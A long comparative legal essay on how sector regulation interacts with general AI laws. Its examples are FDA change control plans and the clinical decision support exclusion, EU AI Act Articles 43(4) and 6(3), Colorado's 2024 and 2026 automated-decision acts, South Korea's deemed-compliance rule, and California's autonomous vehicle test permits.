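Device law is designed for products that stay roughly the same after clearance. A manufacturer must file a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining an AI model on new data often counts as such a change. A company that wanted to improve its program every few months would need a new review each time.

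In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper titled *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Most AI devices it had authorized by then were "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result. An adaptive program could read the same scan differently after an update.

The paper's solution was a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer would submit with its original application. The plan's "pre-specifications" would list what the manufacturer intended to change, such as accuracy, the types of input or, within limits, the intended use. Its "algorithm change protocol" would set out how the manufacturer would collect data, retrain the model, test the result and tell users. If a later change stayed within both parts, the manufacturer would only have to document it.

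Some changes were too large for any plan. The FDA gave the example of an app that analyzes skin images to manage scar healing. Its maker could not use a plan written for that low-risk purpose to turn the app into a tool for diagnosing melanoma.

The FDA had already accepted similar plans for some genetic sequencing tests, so the idea was not entirely new or specific to AI. The agency took its risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which the EU also takes part.

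The FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full. Congress supplied them on 29 December 2022 in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). A manufacturer no longer needs a new application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes the planned changes. The FDA may require labeling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

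Section 515C covers medical devices in general and does not mention AI. Congress turned a proposal about AI into a rule for a whole product sector, while the agency's detailed advice remained specific to AI.

The FDA issued that advice in draft in April 2023 and in final form on 4 December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A plan now has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It can cover updates the software makes automatically as well as those that need human action. Manufacturers should tell users in the labeling that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order.

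The FDA issued another version on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts. It also explains when a change still needs a new application and includes a decision flowchart, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

General AI policy also influenced this sector guidance. The FDA took its 2024 definition of AI from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and described its advice as consistent with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

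### An imaging tool with a fixed accuracy floor

Suppose a company seeks clearance for a program that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans of adults. Its plan lists two changes, retraining the model on new hospital scans and extending the program to two more types of CT scanner.

The plan also sets an accuracy floor. After each retraining, the company must test the program on scans that it did not use for training. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the share of bleeds that the program flags, and for specificity, the share of normal scans that it leaves unflagged. The lower end of each interval must be at least 85%. A simple approximation for the lower end is:

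lower end = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured share and n is the number of scans used to measure it. If the retrained program flags 900 of 1,000 bleeds, p is 0.90 and the lower end is 88.1%, so it passes on sensitivity. If it flags 90 of 100, p is still 0.90 but the lower end is 84.1%, so it fails. The company therefore has to fix the test size and statistical method in advance, or it could choose the combination that gave the best result.

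| Later update | New FDA application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining as planned, with both lower ends above 85% | No | The change and the method are both in the plan |
| Retraining as planned, but the lower end for specificity is 83% | The company cannot release the update under the plan | It misses the accuracy floor |
| Retraining with one radiologist's reading as the correct answer, when the plan required a panel of three | Probably | The change is in the plan, but the method is not |
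| Extension to a listed scanner, with equivalent performance | No | The plan covers it |
| Extension to MRI scans | Yes | The plan covers only CT |
| A new function that flags skull fractures just as accurately | Yes | It is a new use |
| Use on children | Yes | The clearance covers only adults |
| A minor bug fix that does not affect safety or performance | No | It would not need an application even without a plan |

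The 2024 guidance gives examples of changes that require a new review. In one, a company retrains chest X-ray software for checking feeding tubes so that it also detects collapsed lungs. The company must file a new application even though the new function is as accurate as the old one. In another, the maker of a ventilator program has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. That change alone requires a new review.

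A fixed floor also prevents a slow decline over successive updates. If the plan instead let each version be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the program could lose ten points after five updates without breaking the rule. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the manufacturer must compare each new version with the original device, so the total loss cannot exceed the margin.

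Congress added a safeguard for the 510(k) system, in which new devices qualify by comparison with older ones. Under section 515C, a competitor may compare its product only with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise the agency could clear new devices by comparison with software it had never examined. A drawback is that even if planned updates greatly improve the brain-scan program, a competitor needs to match only the original version. The improved version can serve for comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

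### Article 43(4) of the AI Act

The EU's general law has a similar exemption. A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check before sale, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also leaves out changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment, so the exemption can cover retraining that staff carry out by hand.

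The two rules often give the same result for the brain-scan program. In Europe, planned retraining that meets the floor would not require a new assessment, but adding a function for skull fractures would, because that changes the intended purpose.

They differ most in who examines the plan.

| | FDA plan | Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems in any field |
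| Who checks the plan | The FDA, before sale | A notified body for some systems; the provider itself for most uses listed in Annex III |
| Content | Recommended format with a change list, test protocol and risk assessment | Detailed description of the changes and of how the system will stay compliant |
| Change outside the plan | New application if the change is significant | New assessment if the change is substantial |

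In Europe, an outside assessor would review the plan for a brain-scan program, but the provider of a recruitment program usually does its own conformity assessment. The provider can write the plan, approve it and later decide whether an update falls within it, without an outside check. An authority may inspect the documents afterwards. For self-assessed systems, the EU kept the FDA's concept of a planned change but not the prior permission that makes an FDA plan credible.

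Article 43(4) also leaves EU medical device law in place. That law has its own rules on when an assessor must approve a change, so an update that needs no new assessment under the AI Act may still need approval under device law.

A general AI law that does not require approval before sale does not need this exemption. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the 2026 act on automated decisions, requires developers to notify the businesses that use their systems of any "material update", meaning one likely to affect the system's performance or intended use, and to keep records of versions and changes for at least three years. Nobody reviews the update beforehand, whether or not the developer planned it. The FDA's idea can therefore serve as a template only for lawmakers who have already chosen some form of assessment before sale.

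### Did the EU borrow the idea?

The FDA published its paper in April 2019, early enough to have inspired the exemption in Article 43(4), which was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Section 515C and the later guidance came too late to have done so.

This is also one of the closest similarities between a sector rule for AI and the AI Act. Many laws require a new check after a major change, but both of these rules exempt changes that the manufacturer specified at the first approval, because AI can keep learning.

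The Commission's thinking also seems to have changed after the FDA's paper appeared. In its February 2020 White Paper, it noted that AI systems that learn from experience might need repeated assessments over their lifetime. Fourteen months later it proposed that planned changes would need no new assessment. Someone had introduced or developed the idea in between, and the FDA's paper was an obvious possible source.

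But the drafters did not credit the FDA in what is now recital 128. They based the general rule on the established notion of substantial modification in EU product law and gave no source for the exception. The Commission's impact assessment uses medical devices as one example of product regulation, which shows that the Commission knew the field but not that it took this idea from American practice. The EU's participation in the regulators' forum means that European and American officials could also have developed similar ideas from the same discussions. Or the drafters may have worked out the exception for themselves, since exempting expected changes is a fairly natural next step for a law that requires reassessment after unexpected ones.

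It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that the Commission borrowed from the FDA. A consultation response, an internal memo or an interview with a drafter could settle the question. If the Commission did borrow, it took a proposal that the FDA had not yet put into general use and thought might need legislation.

### What a plan asks of manufacturers

The FDA reported in its 2024 guidance that interest in the plans had been strong since the 2019 paper. Most of the applications it had reviewed that included plans were for devices based on machine learning.

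Manufacturers interested in a plan may still not use one, because preparing it takes work. They must predict their future changes, commit to test methods and accept legal risk if they depart from them. A company that rarely retrains its model may find it cheaper to submit a new application occasionally.

Europe can learn only a limited amount from the American experience because it is so short. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022, and the final guidance came two years later. There has been little time to learn whether manufacturers can predict their changes well or whether accuracy floors protect patients in practice. European providers will therefore have little evidence to draw on when they start to rely on Article 43(4).

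### When medical software counts as advice

The second American rule is the 2016 exclusion for clinical decision support software. It applies to software that meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA sets out in its 2026 guidance:

1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
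2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient.

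The first two criteria sort software by the data it uses. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream remains a device. A program can summarize a radiologist's written findings without being a device, but it becomes one if it analyzes the image. The third criterion excludes software for patients, who don't have the training to judge a recommendation.

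The fourth criterion most closely resembles the human-review provisions in general AI laws. The FDA recommends that developers explain the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and which patients their data represent. The software should also point out missing or unusual data in each case. Developers may keep the source code secret but must explain the basis for the software's recommendations in plain language.

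The agency revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the full text, which contains two important changes from the 2022 version.

The first concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to be excluded, according to Hooper Lundy. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the agency still considers such software a device and could change its policy without asking Congress.

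The other change concerns software for urgent decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA used to exclude it under the third criterion, which some critics said had no basis in the statute. The FDA now excludes it under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA might therefore not regulate a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict heart problems in the coming years, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

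### Three tests of human involvement

The scope of both the AI Act and Colorado's 2026 act also depends on the role people play in a decision, but the two laws use different tests.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems whose uses Annex III lists as high-risk. To be exempt, a system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect departures from earlier decision patterns (without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review), or do preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

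Colorado's act applies only to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. This means the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The attorney general may write rules to clarify the term. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

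| | FDA exclusion | AI Act, Article 6(3) | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can a professional check the basis for the advice? | Does the system materially influence the decision? | Did the output affect the decision? |
| A recommendation that a person can review | Can leave device law | Usually stays high-risk if it influences the result | Usually covered |
| Role of human review | A way out of regulation | Relevant to one of four conditions | A right for people after an adverse decision |
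| First judgment | Developer | Provider, with written reasons | Developers and businesses that use the system |

Whether a program that ranks job applicants is regulated can depend on which test the law uses. Suppose the program gives a recruiter its reasons and the data behind each score. Under a test like the FDA's, it could escape regulation because the recruiter can independently review the ranking. Under the AI Act, it would remain high-risk because it profiles applicants. Colorado's act would cover it because the ranking affects who gets an interview. A rejected applicant could then ask for "meaningful human review" where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have authority to overturn the decision and not simply default to the system's output.

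Colorado's reviewer also needs to know the system's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors. The FDA wants developers to explain similar items, but any reviewer would need them, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

The wording of Colorado's law suggests a European source instead. Like the EU's AI Act, it uses the idea of material influence and exempts narrow procedural tasks. Colorado's 2024 act was closer still, because it also exempted systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient review. Article 6(3) of the AI Act has nearly the same condition. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act's text two months before Colorado's governor signed the 2024 act.

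The European exemption emerged during drafting. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every listed use as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council proposed an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and the final negotiations produced the present version. These drafts show no sign of the American exclusion, which had been law since 2016. The texts instead support a line of influence from one general AI law to another.

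Europe did not adopt the FDA's approach for medical software either. Article 6(3) of the AI Act applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, not to regulated products such as medical devices. Under the EU's device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A program that suggests drugs for a doctor to consider might need no clearance in the United States but an outside assessment in Europe.

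### People who defer to the software

The most serious objection to the FDA's fourth criterion is that people may not check software even when they can. The FDA calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alert.

Suppose, for illustration, that a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and that doctors catch 80% of the errors in the recommendations they check. If they check every recommendation, 10 errors get through. If they check only half, 30 do. The exclusion would apply in both cases, because the criterion concerns the software's intended purpose and the information that supports it, which are the same in both.

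The FDA tries to account for this by considering how automated the software is and how quickly the professional must decide, and it suggests usability tests in some cases. But a busy doctor may defer to software even when a decision isn't urgent, particularly after it has been right many times. A detailed explanation may not help if users don't read it, and the FDA warns developers against overloading users with information.

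General AI laws deal with the problem more directly. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, a term already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Colorado's definition of meaningful review covers what the reviewer does as well as what information is available. Neither rule guarantees careful checking, and regulators will struggle to prove that a reviewer accepted the software's answer without checking it. But both treat human review as a duty or a right within a regulated system, whereas under the American exclusion the possibility of review is one reason not to regulate the software as a device.

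### Tools outside both laws

An excluded program may also fall outside a general AI law. Suppose a Colorado hospital uses software that lists suitable antibiotics based on a patient's symptoms and history. If the software meets the four criteria, the FDA does not regulate it as a device. Its recommendations may well materially influence decisions about health care, one of the fields that Colorado's act covers. But except for employment decisions, the act exempts health providers that are subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and operate from a location in Colorado. The exemption also covers contractors that handle patient data for them, often including the software company.

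The hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and anti-discrimination and malpractice law continue to apply. But the act would give the patient no right to an explanation of the recommendation or to human review of it.

Colorado also exempts medical devices that are subject to FDA oversight. The exemption makes sense for a cleared brain-scan program, which has already passed a review. It is less clear whether it covers software that gives a single recommendation, which the FDA calls a device but does not intend to enforce its rules against. If that software counts as subject to oversight, Colorado exempts it because of a federal review that never takes place.

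Defenders of the exclusion can reply that much of this software is low-risk, such as vaccination reminders, drug-interaction warnings and lists of treatments from published guidelines. A licensed professional remains responsible for the decision, and requiring clearance for every reminder would waste the FDA's time. Congress also let the health secretary end the exclusion for a type of software, after notice and comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. These are good reasons for a light federal rule, but they don't explain why a general AI law should exempt the same software without first checking whether another regulator oversees it.

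Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has made the opposite complaint, that the agency reads the exclusion too narrowly. The statute gives this view some support, because it refers to "recommendations" but does not require software to offer several options. Adding a second, worse option does not help a doctor judge the first. The FDA conceded much of this point in practice, though not in law, when it tolerated single recommendations in 2026.

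The agency has a better case on urgent decisions. The statute does not mention time limits, but a doctor who has seconds to act cannot independently review the software's advice. The harder cases are those Covington lists as open questions, such as tools that rely on proprietary algorithms or new sources of data. A large language model, for example, can write a convincing explanation that does not describe how it reached its recommendation, so a doctor could read the whole explanation without reviewing the actual basis for the advice.

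## Counting sector compliance as compliance with the general law

Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions does not apply to medical devices under FDA oversight. It does apply to insurance, but it counts an insurer as compliant if the insurer is subject to the state's insurance law on algorithms. The provision on devices is a carve-out and the one on insurers is deemed compliance, though lawyers often call both exemptions. A firm that follows its sector's rules may not notice the difference, but it matters when those rules cover less than the general law or when the firm breaks them.

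### When the sector rule covers less

A carve-out exempts a firm from the general law, so that law's enforcer has no case to bring. If the general law instead counts sector compliance as compliance with its own requirements, legislators must decide what the firm has to show. They can require it to show that it has followed the sector's rules, that those rules are as strict as the general law, or merely that the rules apply to it.

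Suppose a general AI law requires five things of a bank that uses AI to make loans: a risk plan, tests for bias, notice to customers, reasons for a refusal, and human review on request. Banking rules require only the risk plan and the bias tests.

| Provision in the general law | Bank follows the banking rules | Bank skips its bias tests |
|---|---|---|
| Carve-out for banks | Customers get no notice, reasons or review | Only the banking regulator can act |
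| Compliant if banking rules apply to the bank | Customers get no notice, reasons or review | Only the banking regulator can act |
| Compliant if the bank obeys banking rules | Customers get no notice, reasons or review | The general law applies in full |
| Compliant if banking rules are as strict as the general law | The general law applies in full, because they are not | The general law applies in full |
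| Each banking duty met counts toward the matching general duty | The bank still owes notice, reasons and review | The bank also owes bias tests under the general law |

If a bank is deemed compliant simply because the banking rules apply to it, the effect here is the same as a carve-out. Requiring the banking rules to be equally strict leaves no gap, but the bank then has to satisfy two laws on risk plans and bias. Counting compliance duty by duty avoids both problems but is the hardest to run, because someone must compare the two laws and repeat the comparison whenever either changes. The EU's 2026 mechanism for overlapping product rules comes close to this approach.

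### Colorado's insurance law and the 2024 act

Colorado passed its insurance law on algorithms in 2021, as section 10-3-1104.9 of the state's statutes. It prohibits unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models, and provides for investigations and for rules from the insurance commissioner. Because the law restricts insurers rather than authorizing them to do something, it can be evidence that a sector rule about algorithms shaped a general AI law, but not that a sector authorization did.

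Hall & Evans, a law firm that lobbies for insurers, wrote in its *2024 End of Session Report* (2024) that the 2024 AI bill as introduced would have put insurance companies under "dual regulation". The attorney general would have supervised uses of consumer data that the state's insurance division already regulated. The firm says that it and other lobbyists won an exemption for most of the industry, and it gives the 2021 law as the reason. Lobbyists may exaggerate their success, but the final act does cite section 10-3-1104.9 by number. This is much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between the FDA's change plans and the AI Act, because the later text cites the older rule and a participant has explained how the reference got there.

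The text of the 2024 act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), treated regulated sectors very unequally:

- A high-risk system was outside the act if a federal agency such as the FDA or the FAA had approved, certified or cleared it. This applied whether or not the agency had looked for discrimination.
- A system that met a federal agency's standards was outside the act only if those standards were substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements or stricter.
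- An insurer was in "full compliance" if it was subject to the 2021 law and any rules under it. Companies that developed AI systems for insurers could benefit too.
- A bank or credit union was in full compliance only if its regulator examined it under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI. Those had to be at least as strict as the act, and had to require regular audits for discrimination and steps to reduce it.

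Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

The provision on federal approval is the only one of the four that gave legal relief for holding a sectoral authorization. An FDA clearance would have exempted a diagnostic program from Colorado's general law entirely. The mention of the FAA probably mattered less, because the act's main duties concerned decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and software that flies a drone doesn't make such decisions.

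A bank had to show that its regulator's rules matched the AI act, while an insurer had only to show that insurance law applied to it. An insurer that broke the 2021 law would still have complied with the AI act, and the breach would have been a matter for the insurance commissioner. One possible defense of this difference is that the legislature wrote the 2021 law itself and could judge it adequate, but had no control over what federal banking agencies might publish.

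### What the 2026 act kept and removed

Law firms describe the replacement differently. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls it a "comprehensive regulatory framework". Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls it "narrower and more operational" than the original, and Holland & Knight (2026) says it adds sector carve-outs that were "absent or less developed" in the 2024 act. A comparison of the two statutes shows that the replacement imposes lighter duties, but broadens some exemptions and narrows others.

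Holland & Knight lists insurers among the additions, although the 2024 act already counted them as compliant. The 2026 provision is narrower, because it counts insurers and their affiliates as compliant only "in the practice of insurance", so the act applies to software that an insurer uses to hire staff. It also no longer mentions companies that develop AI for insurers. A vendor of pricing models must now, like other developers, give its customers documentation on training data and known limitations.

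The legislators did not change the test, so an insurer still qualifies by being subject to the 2021 law. The summary in an earlier version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026), described entities as exempt "to the extent the entities comply with other legal obligations". The enacted provision is more generous to insurers, because it does not require them to have complied with anything.

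Hospitals gained the most from the 2026 act. The 2024 act exempted providers under the HIPAA privacy law only for AI recommendations that were not high-risk and that a health professional had to take action to implement. Since most of the act's duties concerned high-risk systems, this exemption relieved providers of little. The 2026 act frees them from most of its duties outside employment, though they must still make disclosures when software helps decide who qualifies for financial assistance. The exemption for medical devices also became broader in one respect, since it now covers devices that the FDA oversees but has not cleared.

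The 2026 act no longer exempts banks. It has no provision that counts bank supervision, or meeting federal standards, as compliance. It also drops the general exemption for federally approved systems, except for medical devices and some related research. Holland & Knight is right that creditors received something new, but the benefit is small. A notice that a lender must send under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act can also serve as the state notice, but only if it meets the state's requirements. The lender avoids sending a second letter but must still give the customer the same information.

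### South Korea's rule for duties met elsewhere

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists medical devices, digital medical products, recruitment and loan assessments among the high-impact fields in South Korea's AI Basic Act. An operator in these fields must manage risks, explain results, provide human oversight, protect users, keep supporting documents for five years, and post the main points on its website or at its premises.

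Article 26(5) of the act's draft enforcement decree contains the deemed compliance rule, which credits identical or similar measures taken under another law. The rule is most naturally read as applying to each measure separately, so a risk plan written for another regulator would count as the risk plan but would not replace a missing plan for explaining results. The ministry's English summary is loosely worded and could be read more broadly, so that partial overlap might excuse all the required measures.

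South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said in its November 2025 announcement that the rule followed consultations with the drug safety ministry, the Financial Services Commission, the nuclear safety regulator, the trade and industry ministry and the privacy commission, but it did not describe their requests. It is therefore unclear whether the drug safety ministry, for example, asked to keep AI devices under its own law or accepted an offer to do so. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a similar provision was already in the September 2025 draft, so the public consultation that followed cannot have produced it. The agencies may have made their case earlier.

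The only law the ministry gave as an example, the Digital Medical Products Act, is a full sectoral authorization law. It has provisions on permission to manufacture digital medical devices, approval of clinical study plans and permission for changes (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2024). It was promulgated in January 2024, eleven months before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, and it covers a field that includes AI diagnostic software. In this case the general AI law does seem to make room for an earlier permission scheme, and the ministry's stated aim of reducing redundant regulation supports that interpretation.

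It is less clear whether the decree in force contains the deemed-compliance rule. The president signed it on 21 January 2026 without some elements of the earlier drafts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) covers operators' duties under the final decree and does not mention deemed compliance. An omission from a client newsletter is weak evidence that the rule was dropped, but the evidence for the rule still comes from the drafts. The evidence for its scope also comes from the drafts, and the ministry gave an example of a qualifying law, not a closed list.

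If the final decree uses the same test, each operator has to judge whether a measure is "similar" enough. A wrong judgment carries little risk for now. An operator that fails to take the required measures first receives a corrective order, and the fine for ignoring it is at most 30 million won. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

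### An insurer, a bank and a hospital

Suppose a car insurer sets premiums using a model with outside consumer data. The model confuses a Colorado driver with someone who has a worse driving record, and the insurer quotes her a price she cannot afford. Under the 2026 act, most companies that cause such an outcome with automated technology must explain the technology's role within 30 days, tell the person how to correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The act does not require the insurer to do any of this. The 2021 law protects her against unfair discrimination, but a mix-up of records may not count as discrimination, so she would have to rely on other laws.

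The legislators seem to have seen part of this problem. In the same act, they gave the insurance commissioner power, effective immediately, to write or update rules on insurers' notices and disclosures. But the commissioner does not have to use this power, and the provision does not mention human review.

In South Korea, deemed compliance probably never comes up for the pricing model. The act's list of high-impact fields names loan assessments but not insurance pricing, though officials could read "assessments" broadly enough to cover it. An insurer in doubt can ask the science ministry, which under the draft decree generally has 30 days to answer and may extend that once. The driver could still request an explanation, as far as one is feasible, under a general right held by anyone affected by AI.

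Colorado's 2024 act would have excused a bank that used an AI lending model if the bank's regulator had suitable rules on AI. The 2026 act instead requires a bank that refuses a loan based on an automated score to tell the applicant what the software did and how to get more information, correct data and request human review. The bank can add this to the federal notice it already sends. The act says such a notice may carry a "brief statement" about the technology, so it is somewhat unclear how much detail is enough. The attorney general has until January 2027 to write rules on the disclosures, and may use them to settle how the state and federal notices fit together.

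Korea's general AI law expressly treats a bank's lending model as high-impact. The bank could count measures it already takes under financial law toward compliance, if they are similar enough, and would have to take the remaining measures itself. It might also be able to rely on its supplier, because under the draft decree a developer's measures count for a company that uses the system without substantially changing its functions.

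The hospital's brain-scan program is the clearest case in Colorado. The 2024 act would have exempted it once the FDA cleared it. The 2026 act exempts it both as a device under FDA oversight and because the hospital is a HIPAA provider. Neither exemption affects liability for unlawful discrimination through the program.

In South Korea, the general law still covers the same program. Its maker needs permission under the Digital Medical Products Act, and the measures it takes to get that permission could count toward compliance with the AI Basic Act. This deemed compliance rule was in the draft's article on safety measures, so it probably would not cover the separate duty to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact AI.

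| Case | Colorado's 2024 act, never applied | Colorado's 2026 act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's pricing model | Compliant because the 2021 insurance law applies | Compliant for insurance business; the model's vendor is covered | Probably not high-impact; general right to request an explanation |
| Bank's lending model | Compliant only if the rules of its regulator are as strict as the act | Covered; a federal notice can double as the state notice | High-impact; similar measures under financial law may count |
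| Hospital's diagnostic device | Outside the act after FDA clearance | Outside the act, with liability law unchanged | High-impact; measures under the Digital Medical Products Act may count |

### Duplicate duties and the real standard

Supporters of deemed compliance want to spare firms duplicate work. Without the deemed-compliance provision for insurers in Colorado's 2024 act, an insurer would have needed a risk management program and regular impact assessments for the attorney general, on top of whatever the insurance commissioner required for the same model. The two officials might also have disagreed on whether a price was discriminatory, leaving the insurer unable to satisfy both.

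This argument depends on how demanding the general law is, and the argument has become weaker in Colorado. As Holland & Knight explains, the 2026 act drops the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs and annual impact assessments. Insurers are now excused mainly from providing notices, corrections and human review. Those cost much less than the duties that prompted the complaint about dual regulation, and the 2021 law may not have an equivalent for each. Legislators could have removed the duplication more narrowly, as they did for creditors, by accepting an insurance notice that contains the same information.

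The objection to deemed compliance is that the sector regulator ends up setting the real standard. If Colorado's insurance commissioner relaxes a rule, an insurer can do less and still comply with the AI act, even though nobody has amended it. The attorney general, who enforces the act against everyone else, has no say. Compliance with the AI act, by contrast, is no defense under any other law.

Sector regulators know the products and may well set a better standard, but they may be checking for something else. The FDA and Korea's drug safety ministry examine whether a device is safe and works, which does little to establish whether a patient can get an explanation. Financial rules can fall short even within finance. In *인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구*, a Korean study of AI credit scoring, Jang finds such systems weak on explanation and robustness, and sees risks of discrimination and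 lost privacy for people with little financial history. Jang calls for new principles for AI credit scoring, revised discrimination and privacy laws, and stronger remedies. If Jang is right, a broad reading of "similar measures" would let a bank satisfy the AI Basic Act by following rules that already need repair. Reading the term measure by measure would do much less harm.

Critics of the Korean drafts worried about more than deemed compliance. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government made the act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" by delaying its consequences and minimizing its reach. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, also reports the opposite fear, that the rules would damage competitiveness. For now, the grace period probably weakens the act more than deemed compliance does, because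 it also covers firms that have no sector rules to rely on.

### Whether legislators can take such provisions back

Colorado's legislators showed that exemptions for banks and for federal standards can be undone by removing them, but they did so under easy conditions. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that after a federal lawsuit against the 2024 act, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it in the summer of 2026. No bank had yet relied on the exemption, so withdrawing it disrupted nothing. The legislators also cut the act's duties, so the law that now covers banks is lighter than the one that exempted them.

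The insurance provision survived the same rewrite. Insurers already had five years of sector law and a regulator, while the bank provision depended on guidance that banking agencies might never issue in the required form. This fits the theory of path dependence, but insurers' lobbyists had also won the point once before, and banks may have had little reason to defend an exemption that was so hard to use. The statutes don't show which explanation matters most.

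South Korea's rule should be easier to adjust, because its details are in a decree. The government amended the decree on 20 July 2026, six months after it took effect, to carry out changes to the act. If measures under drug law did not protect patients enough, the government could probably narrow the rule by amending the decree again, though it would first have to persuade the ministry that wrote those measures.

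## From test permits to general frameworks

Companies need permission to test some AI systems in public, long before those systems go on sale. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, and the EU's and Taiwan's general AI laws now also include rules for trials. California issued its first test-permit rules in 2014, ten years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the California conditions are detailed enough to compare line by line.

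### What a California test permit requires

California's vehicle law allows cars to run in autonomous mode on public roads only under the rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a permit to run a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

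The application centers on the company's safety argument, or safety case. It must cover at least 14 subjects, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), and the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. For nearly a decade, the federal road safety agency has only invited companies to submit self-assessments, which it does not approve or comment on.

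One of the required subjects is "AI safety". In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that machine learning creates risks of its own and that industry groups increasingly treat them separately. The department did not prescribe a technical standard because no single standard covers automated driving systems. Companies must instead say which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the safety case. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, tied compliance to harmonized standards that were not ready.

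In the first phase, the test driver must watch the road, the vehicle and the driving system, and be able to take over immediately. The company can cover the required $5 million for damages through insurance, its own funds or a surety bond (a guarantee from a third party).

In 2026 the DMV dropped California's best-known reporting duty for autonomous vehicles. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* had required companies to keep data on "disengagements", occasions when the autonomous mode switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required it. The DMV said the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary interventions. The old definition looks narrower than that, but companies could still differ on when safety required switching off.

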